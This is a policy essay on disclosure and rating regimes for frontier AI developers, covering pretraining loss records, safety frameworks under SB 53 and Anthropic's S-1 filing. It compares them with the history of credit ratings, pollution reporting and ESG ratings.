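Two of the most revealing disclosures of late 2026 had little to do with AI safety laws. On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published a record of its base models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

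Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A model that gives the correct token a 50% chance every time has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it an 80% chance has a loss of 0.22. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code.

METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) and found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If "early 2026" means February, the loss fell further in the next nine months than in the previous four years, because nine months at the new rate equal more than five years at the old one.

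This is surprising because progress normally slows. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 11%. Starting from 2.0, the first increase cuts it by 0.22, the second by 0.20 and the third by 0.17. If a company increased its computing power at a steady rate, the loss would therefore fall more and more slowly. Something else must have improved a good deal, most likely the training methods.

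The record covers one company and one kind of text, and a lower loss doesn't translate directly into dangerous abilities. OpenAI also chose to publish the record, and might not have done so if the curve had been less impressive. But METR, an outside group, could use the raw numbers to calculate something that no grade or summary would have shown, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the calculation. None of the safety laws in the table requires a developer to publish this kind of series.

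In an amended S-1 dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its safety framework's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a large enough acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on its expectations and overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

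Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The filing doesn't show whether METR's criticism influenced Anthropic, but investors got a clearer statement in November than readers of the risk report had in August.

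Securities law gives a company a strong reason to be candid. If a share filing leaves out something important, investors who lose money can sue, and their losses may run to billions of dollars. Companies therefore usually warn of every conceivable danger, since a needless warning does them little harm, and readers learn to ignore most of the warnings. Anthropic's statement is more informative because it concerns a definite fact, whether the company has met its own threshold. But investors may also see rapid progress as good news, so this case doesn't show that a company would be equally candid in a share filing about a danger that falls only on outsiders.

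### How much should stay secret

Developers have a good reason to withhold information that is itself dangerous. A report that explained exactly how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would show attackers how to do the same. Details of security measures can help thieves. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed, give their reasons, and keep the full version for five years.

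Commercial secrets are a harder case, because protecting them is partly in the public interest. If a developer had to publish a training method that took years to find, its rivals could copy it at once, and the developer would have less reason to look for another. Copying could also speed up a race that many safety researchers want to slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment, on the grounds that the evidence could accelerate other developers. This argument is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. Readers of that assessment have to trust METR's judgement in a way that readers of its work on OpenAI's loss record do not.

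The risk of lawsuits also discourages disclosure. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that a summary written for the EU could expose a developer to copyright claims in the United States, and that some developers may respond by not launching models in Europe. That would hurt European users. But the risk of lawsuits is a weak argument for secrecy, because a copyright holder with a valid claim has good reason to want the information.

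Most of the laws try to resolve the conflict by giving regulators the information they withhold from the public. New York's original bill would have let the public see redacted safety plans and the attorney general see the full versions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Narayan suggests that New York could go further and share confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

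Confidential reporting works well if the regulator has the staff to understand what it receives and the will to act on it. In the Nimrod case, BAE gave the impression that it had finished its work on the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence didn't read the reports carefully enough to notice the gaps. When information is published, more people may notice a mistake. Independent researchers brought the RubyGems incident to light, and METR worked out how fast OpenAI's loss was falling. It would be sensible to keep dangerous instructions and security details confidential but publish test results, computing power and anonymised accounts of incidents, including near misses.

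### Whether disclosure duties lead firms to promise less

Safety frameworks used to be voluntary, and a developer that broke its own risked some embarrassment. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its published framework can be fined. Critics of this approach worry that companies will respond by promising less. A company could avoid almost all the legal risk by writing "we will consider appropriate measures" instead of "we will pause development if a model passes this test."

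The recent retreat from specific commitments fits this worry, but it has other explanations. xAI dropped its capability thresholds in August 2025, the month before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause in February 2026, the month after the law took effect, but tied the new wording to what competitors do. The fine is also probably too small to have caused the retreat. If a developer sees a 10% chance of breaking a promise, a $1 million fine adds $100,000 to the promise's expected cost, which is trivial compared with the cost of pausing a frontier model. A $600 million fine would add $60 million, giving the developer's lawyers a much stronger reason to make the wording vague. Stricter penalties could therefore lead developers to promise less unless the law also sets a minimum.

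SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover certain topics, including how the developer assesses catastrophic risk and protects its model weights, but lets the developer decide how strict to be on each. The developer can later weaken its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The California report's proposal for state-set standards would go further, because a company could no longer reduce its legal duties by rewriting its own framework.

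Duties to report results may also discourage testing, as economic theory predicts. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the assessments their frameworks call for, so a developer that plans fewer assessments has less to report. The Code of Practice reduces this problem by requiring its signatories to test every model with systemic risk, although they still choose many of the methods.

Researchers could check whether SB 53 made frameworks vaguer by comparing how specific they were before and after the law, at companies above and below the $500 million revenue threshold. If only the larger companies' frameworks became vaguer, the law would be a more likely cause than competition. But only a dozen or so developers have published frameworks, and the few below the threshold differ from the larger companies in so many other ways that the comparison would probably be inconclusive.

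## Credit ratings: how a trusted scale failed

There are too few AI developers for researchers to learn much by comparing them, but credit rating agencies have graded hundreds of thousands of bonds since 1909. Economists have studied the effects of changes in who pays for ratings, which rules rely on them and how many agencies compete.

### What a grade means and how to check it

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Standard & Poor's (S&P) uses a scale from AAA down to D, which means the borrower has already defaulted. Bonds rated BBB− or better are "investment grade", and the rest are "speculative" or "junk". S&P's ratings reflect only the chance of default, while those of its main rivals, Moody's and Fitch, also reflect how much lenders would lose in a default (White, 2013, *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*).

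Anyone can check such a scale by waiting and counting defaults. Bonds with lower grades should default more often than bonds with higher ones, and each grade should indicate the same level of risk over time. A scale can pass the first test but fail the second. If an agency moved every bond up a grade, the order would stay the same, but a pension fund allowed to buy only investment-grade bonds would take more risk.

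Counting defaults is a good way to check grades in the middle of the scale. Suppose 2,000 bonds have a grade that should mean a 1% chance of default in a year. If the grade is accurate, about 20 would default, and rarely more than 30 if the defaults are independent. If the true chance were 2%, about 40 would default, and the error would probably show within a year. The top grade is much harder to check. If AAA should mean a one in 10,000 chance of default in a year, 500 bonds would produce one default every 20 years on average, and it could take a decade or two to notice that the true chance was five times higher.

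### From investor-pays to issuer-pays

John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, in a manual on railroad bonds that he sold to investors. No regulation used these ratings, and public information explained most of them. Investors evidently still valued them. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, the bond's price fell, which raised its yield.

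In 1936 US federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. State insurance regulators later adopted similar rules, and pension regulators followed in the 1970s. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of approved rating agencies and put Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. It approved only four more in the next 25 years, and mergers brought the number back to three.

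These rules made a good rating valuable even to a buyer who learned nothing from it. In the years before the 2008 crisis, a bank that held privately issued mortgage securities rated AA or better needed capital equal to only 1.6% of their value, instead of 4%, according to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*. On $1 billion of securities, the higher rating cut the requirement from $40 million to $16 million, so a bank could prefer an AA rating even if it knew the rating was too generous.

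Around 1970 the agencies began charging bond issuers instead of investors. White says nobody has thoroughly explored why, but offers two likely reasons. Cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share a manual that only one of them had bought. Issuers also needed ratings to sell bonds to regulated buyers, so they were willing to pay. The conflict of interest was obvious from the start. In 1968 The New York Times asked an S&P vice-president whether charging municipal borrowers might create one, and the vice-president said no.

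Moody's started charging companies for bond ratings in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, many of which both had rated. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

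Jiang and colleagues report in a summary of the study that the average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. It lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. The effect of the fees was fairly small, but it was real. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, and they should have risen for other bonds too if S&P had just been correcting ratings that were too strict.

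### How mortgage securities got AAA ratings

The damage was much greater in mortgage securities. Banks pooled hundreds or thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. The junior tranches took the first losses, so the senior ones could be safer than the average loan in the pool. Issuers then repeated the process with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), many of which pooled tranches of mortgage securities. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that 70% to 85% of the securities in a typical deal were rated AAA.

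The safety of a senior tranche depends heavily on whether loans default together. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the senior tranche loses money only if more than 15 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 27,000. Now suppose each loan's chance of default is 3% in nine years out of ten and 23% in the tenth, when house prices fall. The average is still 5%, but the senior tranche loses money in nearly every bad year, so the chance of a loss is almost one in ten.

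Benmelech and Dlugosz conclude that one of the main causes of the disaster was reliance on models that did not allow for defaults rising together across the economy. The CDOs they examined pooled other securities and were less diversified than they looked. The average one held about 150 securities, but about 75% of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006, and most depended on American housing. The deals also had similar structures, so an error in a model affected many of them.

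The agencies had little evidence of what would happen in a bad year. American house prices rose by about 125% between 1997 and 2006, so borrowers who couldn't keep up their payments could usually sell at a profit. Up to 15 September 2007, S&P had recorded defaults on only 0.04% of the mortgage securities it first rated AAA and 1.09% of those it first rated BBB, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate report. The ratings would have passed any test based on counting defaults. But the figures came mostly from years of rising prices, and lenders had meanwhile relaxed their standards.

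By the end of June 2009, S&P had downgraded 90% of the AAA-rated CDO securities issued between 2005 and 2007, and had cut 80% to junk. For simpler mortgage securities from the same years, White gives figures of 63% downgraded and 52% cut to junk.

A downgrade is a change of opinion, not a default, so these figures partly reflect the agencies' alarm in 2009. The Progressive Policy Institute, in a defence of issuer-pays, points out that lower-rated mortgage securities and CDOs did default more often over ten years than higher-rated ones. The ratings still ranked securities by risk, but AAA no longer indicated as little risk as it had before. The correct ranking did little to help banks that had set aside almost no capital against AAA securities because the rules treated them as nearly riskless.

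### Honest mistakes and fees

The three big agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex securities, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. That gave them a motive to be lenient, but it doesn't show that they were. White thinks pressure from issuers made the ratings worse, but that they would have been too optimistic without it, because nearly everyone in the market believed house prices could only rise.

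Rating shopping probably explains part of the failure. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had published only the best rating they could get. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, which gave issuers less opportunity to shop. Agencies can also loosen their standards to win business, which Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, call catering.

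The best evidence of leniency comes from comparing an agency's ratings with the results of its own model. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, did this for 916 CDOs rated by one leading agency. They found that the agency often made the AAA tranche larger than its model allowed, so a bad model could not have been the only problem.

In the 2009 version of the paper, Griffin and Tang report that 84% of the adjustments were upward and that AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied. Where the model implied the smallest AAA share, 42.6% of the deal, the agency rated 69.4% AAA. Where it implied the largest share, about 85%, the agency hardly changed it. As a result, deals of quite different quality looked similar.

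Neither the experience of a CDO's manager nor extra protection such as insurance explained the adjustments, though an agency might have good reason to adjust for things its model leaves out. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA. After accounting for both the adjustments and the looser standard, they estimate that the AAA tranches deserved BBB on average, which would have made them worth about $86 billion less in total.

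*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares two departments with different financial incentives at a single rating agency. It finds that the department that issued ratings made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored the same kind of deals afterwards. CDOs that received more favourable assumptions from the ratings department were also more likely to be downgraded later. If the agency had simply not understood the risks, both departments should have made much the same mistakes.

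Issuers could also design deals to fit the agencies' rating models. The people who put CDOs together had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the likely rating before they asked for one. They could keep adjusting a deal until it only just qualified for AAA, and any error in the model would then probably be in their favour.

### When a rival helps and when it hurts

Politicians have often called for more competition between rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested the idea in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, using the growth of Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 but about a third by 2007. Its growth varied widely by industry. Its average share rose from 17% in the late 1990s to 42% in the early 2000s in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in most of the transport industry.

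As Fitch's market share rose, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings tracked bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less accurately. In one of Becker and Milbourn's estimates, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large.

Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, so harder-to-predict defaults don't seem to explain the worse ratings. Ratings shopping is also an unlikely explanation, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition gave agencies less reason to protect their reputations by reducing the future profits they could expect from a good one. They don't claim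 that competition always has this effect, and cite a study of insurers in which the arrival of a second rater improved ratings.

A competitor that investors pay seems to have the opposite effect. Egan-Jones, a small American agency, sells its ratings to investors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of 588 companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them, using data from 1999 to 2011. According to a CFA Institute summary, S&P's ratings became three times more responsive to changes in credit risk, and investors reacted more strongly to its downgrades.

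Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so it may have picked those whose risk was about to change. But S&P seems to have responded only when the Egan-Jones rating was lower than its own. This suggests S&P was worried about looking lenient and wasn't simply copying a competitor. Egan-Jones could embarrass S&P but, unlike Fitch, didn't compete with it for issuers' fees.

Investor-paid ratings are not necessarily better. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies on corporate bonds and found neither kind consistently stricter or more accurate. S&P did better than the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. When rules depend on ratings, investors as well as issuers can want inflated ones. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found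 that Egan-Jones tends to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which helps investors who want a high return without having to hold more capital.

### The case for letting issuers pay

The main argument for having issuers pay for ratings is that everyone can then see them. An investor who pays for a rating can't easily stop others from using it, so too few investors will pay. *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2017) adds that agencies paid by investors profit from an opaque market, as Stahl and Strausz found for certifiers paid by buyers.

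Supporters can also point to a long record outside mortgage securities. White finds that in the three decades after the switch, no agency noticeably gave in to its clients over company, city or government bonds. Agencies did make mistakes, such as rating the energy company Enron investment grade until five days before its bankruptcy in 2001. But Benmelech and Dlugosz judge that corporate ratings were well calibrated, partly because Moody's rarely had to correct them by many notches, the smallest steps on the scale.

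| Year | Average downgrade, corporate bonds | Average downgrade, mortgage and other pooled securities |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1.8 notches | 2.9 notches |
| 2006 | 1.3 notches | 2.5 notches |
| 2007 | 1.4 notches | 4.7 notches |
| 2008, to September | 2.2 notches | 5.6 notches |

Moody's downgraded 30% of the corporate bonds it rated at least once in 2002, so the small average doesn't mean companies had an easy time.

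Issuers paid the same agencies for both corporate and mortgage ratings, so the issuer-pays model can't fully explain why the mortgage ratings failed. Companies publish accounts that anyone can use to question a rating, and they can't avoid S&P or Moody's by refusing to pay. Corporate ratings also drew on decades of default records that covered several recessions. Issuers of pooled securities, however, could avoid an agency by withholding the information it needed. A conflict of interest seems to do the most harm when outsiders can't check the rating and the client can avoid the agency.

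### What changed after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US federal agencies to remove ratings from most of their rules. Sangiorgi and Spatt call the change incomplete because it did not apply to state governments or directly to international regulators. In 2020, the Federal Reserve still relied on ratings to decide which companies' bonds it could buy, according to the Progressive Policy Institute.

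Issuers still pay for their ratings. The Senate voted for an amendment by Al Franken to have a public board choose the agency that rates each complex security, but the final act only required a study of the idea. The act also tried to make agencies liable for ratings quoted in official offering documents. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, and the SEC stopped requiring issuers of asset-backed securities to include them. Sangiorgi and Spatt describe the attempt as "spectacularly unsuccessful".

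The threat of punishment did not clearly make ratings more accurate either. In a 2015 study, Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Dodd-Frank Act. After the act, agencies gave lower ratings and issued more warnings about companies that did not default, and their downgrades gave investors less information. An agency that fears blame for missing a default can protect itself by rating companies too harshly, which also makes ratings less accurate.

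New competitors have made little difference to the big three. White found in 2013 that the seven smaller approved agencies together had about 3.5% of outstanding ratings. Sangiorgi and Spatt report that the SEC has come to encourage ratings that issuers did not ask for, which earlier regulators discouraged as a form of extortion. Coffee (2010) argues that piecemeal measures cannot remove the conflict of interest, and discusses having subscribers pay instead of issuers. Some Chinese agencies are now trying subscriber payment after several top-rated companies defaulted, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025).

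### Rating events that almost never happen

Becker and Milbourn call feedback on the accuracy of credit ratings "slow and imprecise", because defaults are infrequent and can come many years after the rating. For AI catastrophes the feedback would be far worse. Suppose a rater gives 20 frontier models its top grade, meaning that each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, when the true chance is one in 100. There would still be a 37% chance of five years without a catastrophe, compared with 99% if the rating were correct. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be less than three times as likely under a correct rating as under one that understated the risk by a factor of 100.

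That calculation assumes that the models fail independently, which may not be true. If one jailbreak works on many of them, they could fail together, as mortgages did, after a long period in which every rating looked right. The rater might not learn of its error until the catastrophe, or might never learn of it if the models were withdrawn first.

An AI rater could test itself on more common events, such as successful jailbreaks or agents deleting files. This would be worth doing because it would quickly expose careless raters, but success wouldn't show that a rater could also judge the chance of a catastrophe. Many investors trusted the agencies' mortgage ratings because the agencies had rated companies and governments well for decades.

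## Environmental disclosure: what happened when firms had to publish

Instruments can measure a factory's pollution every day, whereas investors can wait decades to learn whether a top credit rating was right. Since the 1980s governments have made thousands of factories, power plants and water suppliers publish pollution figures. The rules often apply only to sites above a certain size, so researchers can compare sites that had to publish with similar ones that did not.

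### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. After a smaller leak at the company's plant in West Virginia the next year, Americans wanted to know what their local factories were handling. In 1986 Congress passed a "right-to-know" law that created the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they release into the air, water and ground, but the inventory doesn't require them to release less. The inventory covers more than 650 chemicals and 20,000 plants, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Air Pollutant Report Help*.

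*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) studied the first release of the pollution figures, in June 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and companies that reported pollution lost an average of $4.1 million in share value that day. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a fall of only 0.4%. But if investors had already assumed the worst about companies that kept quiet, as the theory of unravelling predicts, the figures could not have disappointed them.

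Konar and Cohen (1997) found in *Information As Regulation* that the companies whose share prices had fallen most after disclosure later cut their emissions by more than others in their industry. Pressure from investors may not fully explain this, because these companies may also have had the most room for cheap cuts.

Releases reported to the US Toxics Release Inventory fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. By itself, this is weak evidence that disclosure reduced pollution, though supporters of disclosure often cite it. Nobody had kept comparable records before the inventory began, and it covered the whole country from the start, so there is no earlier trend or comparison group to measure the fall against. Other rules were also changing. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* (Fraas and Egorenkov, 2018) estimates that printing and paper plants made important cuts in toxic air pollution as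 they prepared for direct limits on it. Oil refineries reported a fall of more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, according to Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, but they also faced state rules on toxic chemicals.

The totals are in pounds, which is a poor measure of danger because a pound of lead in a mine's waste heap counts the same as a pound of lead dust over a town. EPA's *2020 TRI National Analysis* (2022) gives total releases of 3.04 billion pounds. Metal mines accounted for 45% of that, mostly as waste they left on their own land.

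Reported pollution may also have fallen more than actual pollution did. Plants without good measurements can submit what the EPA calls "reasonable estimates", and the agency acknowledges that the accuracy of these estimates varies widely. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, says it was preparing a story about a large company's pollution when it learned that the company had submitted wrong figures.

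De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. The large drops that companies reported did not always match the drops in the air. De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many sets of figures that range from very small to very large, low first digits are the most common, a pattern known as Benford's law:

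Share of numbers that start with digit d = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the reported numbers should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who make up numbers rarely reproduce this pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not fit it. The test can't distinguish deliberate misreporting from careless estimates, but either would make the reported fall less reliable. The problem may be fixable, since Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that lead figures became more accurate after the EPA changed its rules in 2001.

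### Water suppliers that had to tell their customers

Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to produce a yearly report for customers that lists contaminants and any violations of federal standards. Suppliers that serve at least 10,000 people must mail the report to customers, while smaller ones can use less direct methods.

*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) compares larger and smaller drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts, using data on 517 of them from 1990 to 2003. Before the disclosure rule, the large suppliers committed a violation about once every two years. *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, by the same authors, reports that mailing water quality reports to customers cut the large suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%, to about one every three years or slightly longer, and that the more serious health violations fell by 40%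 to 57%.

A national follow-up found evidence that disclosure reduces violations, but no clear evidence that mailing the reports does. In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) used data on 46,900 suppliers from 1990 to 2001. They matched each supplier that served more than 500 people, and so had to publish its report, with a similar smaller one that only had to provide it on request. Yearly health violations fell by 0.023 per supplier among those that had to publish and rose by 0.016 among the smaller ones. The difference of 0.039 is about a third of the average for suppliers that had to publish. Across the roughly 21,000 suppliers above the cut-off, it would mean about 820 fewer violations a year.

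The effect lasted for all four years of data after the rule. Baker and colleagues also ran the calculation as if the rule had begun in 1994, 1995, 1996 or 1997. They found no effect for any of those years, which is what we would expect if the two groups were otherwise on similar paths. But when they left out suppliers serving more than 10,000 people and adjusted for size in their usual way, they could no longer detect an effect. Mailing reduced violations in one version of their analysis but not in another.

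It isn't clear why disclosure worked. Customers can't switch to another water company, and they drink so little of the water they buy that switching to bottled water would hardly affect sales. In earlier work, Bennear and Olmstead thought fear of a political reaction was a plausible explanation. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from the reports, because suppliers already had to monitor violations and report them to the state. In the national data, however, suppliers responded about equally in rich and poor areas and in Democratic and Republican ones. Baker and colleagues now think the most likely explanation is that the yearly report led managers to improve how they ran their systems.

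Suppliers can also reduce violations in ways that don't make the water safer. Extra chlorine kills more microbes but can create chemicals that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues found no increase in violations for these chemicals, but such violations were too rare for this finding to be very reassuring. They also cite earlier evidence that some suppliers timed or chose their water samples to avoid recording a violation, but could not check for this nationally. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the reports improved little over the years in scope, quality or use.

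### Greenhouse gases, and the plants that did not have to report

Since 2010, American sites that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of greenhouse gases a year have had to report their emissions to the EPA, which publishes them online. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) examined 2,055 coal, oil and gas power plants using data from 2004 to 2018. Anyone willing to find and clean the government's data could already get emissions figures for power plants of all sizes, so the new programme mainly made the larger plants' figures more prominent.

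Plants in the programme cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by about 7% relative to plants outside it, or by 4% to 10% in other versions of the calculation. Much of the cut seems to have come from switching fuels, since coal and oil plants in the programme were more likely to switch than those outside it. But natural gas became cheap during the same years, and if switching was more profitable at large plants, some of them would have switched without the programme.

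A more serious problem appeared when Yang and colleagues added up each company's plants. They found no fall in companies' average emission rates. At companies with both kinds of plant, the rates at plants that did not report rose by 25% or 56%, depending on the calculation. Suppose a company generates 90% of its electricity at plants that report and 10% at plants that don't, and all of them start with the same emission rate:

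Change in the company's average = 0.9 × (−7%) + 0.1 × 56% = −0.7%

The published figures would look good, but nearly all of the improvement would disappear from the company's average. Yang and colleagues conclude that companies deliberately moved emissions out of view. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the fall at individual plants. About 93% of the yearly company records belonged to companies with at least one plant in the programme, which left only about 50 records for comparison. The margin of error is so wide that companies' average rates could have fallen by nearly 7%.

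Other American evidence is mixed. Tomar (2019), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that industrial sites cut emissions by 7.9% after the programme published their data. Measuring emissions without publishing them seemed to have no effect. Managers apparently compared their sites' emissions with competitors' and worried about future laws. But Yang and colleagues note that Daniel Matisoff found no effect from earlier state programmes that made power plants report.

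Britain has required listed companies to publish their total emissions in their annual reports since 2013. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies elsewhere in Europe. It used emissions records that accredited outsiders had verified for the EU's carbon market, so the companies could not have produced the result just by changing their estimates. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% more than the others, with no significant change in their profit margins.

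The 24 companies are a small group, all from one country. Anything else that mainly affected British companies after 2013, such as the fall in the pound after the 2016 Brexit vote, could look like an effect of the rule. Downar and colleagues also could not tell whether companies had moved emissions outside Europe.

In both countries much of the information was already public, but companies still responded when it became easier to find. Downar and colleagues cite a similar result for safety. When an American law made mining companies put their accidents and safety citations in their annual reports, their mines became safer, even though a government agency had already published the same records.

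### Indonesia's coloured grades

The closest precedent for publicly grading AI developers is PROPER, a programme that Indonesia's environmental agency began in 1995. The agency had little power to enforce pollution limits, so it graded factories by colour and published the grades. Shakeb Afsah, Benoît Laplante and David Wheeler studied the programme for the World Bank and reported the results for its first 187 factories.

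| Colour | Meaning | June 1995 | December 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Among the cleanest in the world | 0 | 0 |
| Green | Clearly better than the law requires | 5 | 4 |
| Blue | Meets the legal standard | 61 | 72 |
| Red | Makes some effort but falls short of the standard | 115 | 108 |
| Black | Makes no effort and causes serious damage | 6 | 3 |

In June the agency publicly praised the five green factories but told the others their grades in private. Those with bad grades had until December to improve before the agency started naming them. By then the share of factories that met the legal standard had risen from 35% to 41%, and half of the factories graded black had earned a better grade, so the threat of being named may have led factories to improve.

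These figures have no comparison group. Jorge García, Thomas Sterner and Afsah later analysed emissions at individual factories and found that they responded quickly, with the strongest response among factories with poor records. Their study is better evidence, although the agency did not choose the factories at random and Afsah had helped to create the programme.

PROPER also graded a factory blue if it met the law, however dirty its competitors were, whereas AILuminate's "Good" depends on how other chatbots perform. The agency could inspect factories and didn't rely only on their own reports. Hired auditors may not have been an adequate substitute for government inspectors. In a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors whom factories chose and paid often understated pollution.

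A rater without official powers can sometimes have an effect too. In India, the Centre for Science and Environment, a campaigning organisation, graded large pulp and paper mills. Baker and colleagues cite a study which found that the mills then reduced their pollution, with larger reductions in richer areas. The Future of Life Institute is closer to this position, since it can't compel developers to answer its questions.

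### Why ESG raters disagree

Investors can buy ratings of a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six of the main raters. Correlations between pairs of raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas Moody's and S&P agree almost perfectly on credit ratings.

Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement between raters into three parts: scope (which topics a rater covers), measurement (how it scores each topic) and weights (how much each topic counts). If one rater gives a company 7.0 out of 10 and another gives it 4.2, the 7.0 can be changed into the 4.2 one step at a time.

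| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| First rater: 8 for pollution and 6 for worker safety, with equal weights | 7.0 |
| Measurement: replace the 8 for pollution with the second rater's 4 | 5.0 |
| Scope: add lobbying, with a score of 2 and a fifth of the weight | 4.4 |
| Weights: count pollution for 50% and worker safety for 30% | 4.2 |

In this example, measurement accounts for 2.0 of the 2.8 points of disagreement. Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the real disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weights. Measurement can differ because one rater judges a company's treatment of workers by how many leave each year, for instance, and another by how many sue. Raters also seem to let their overall opinion of a company influence their scores on separate topics.

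This suggests that arguments over how much each topic should count in AI scorecards may matter less than they appear to. Two scorecards with identical weights would still produce different ratings if one based its security score on a developer's published policy and the other on whether an outside team had stolen a model. Low agreement between ratings also weakens the pressure to improve, because a company with one bad rating can usually point to a better one.

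More disclosure won't necessarily make raters agree. Dane Christensen, George Serafeim and Anywhere Sikochi found in 2022 that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. A long report gives each rater more material to interpret. Figures that every company calculates the same way would leave less room for interpretation than extra pages of policy.

### How far AI meets the same conditions

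Environmental disclosure worked best when companies had to report something that others could measure. Carbon dioxide emissions depend closely on how much of each fuel a plant burns, so Yang and colleagues could recalculate them from fuel records. When they did, their estimated effect fell from 7% to about 4%. The closest equivalent in AI is the computing power used to train a model, which an inspector could check against records of chips and electricity. Incidents can also be counted once regulators define them, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe.

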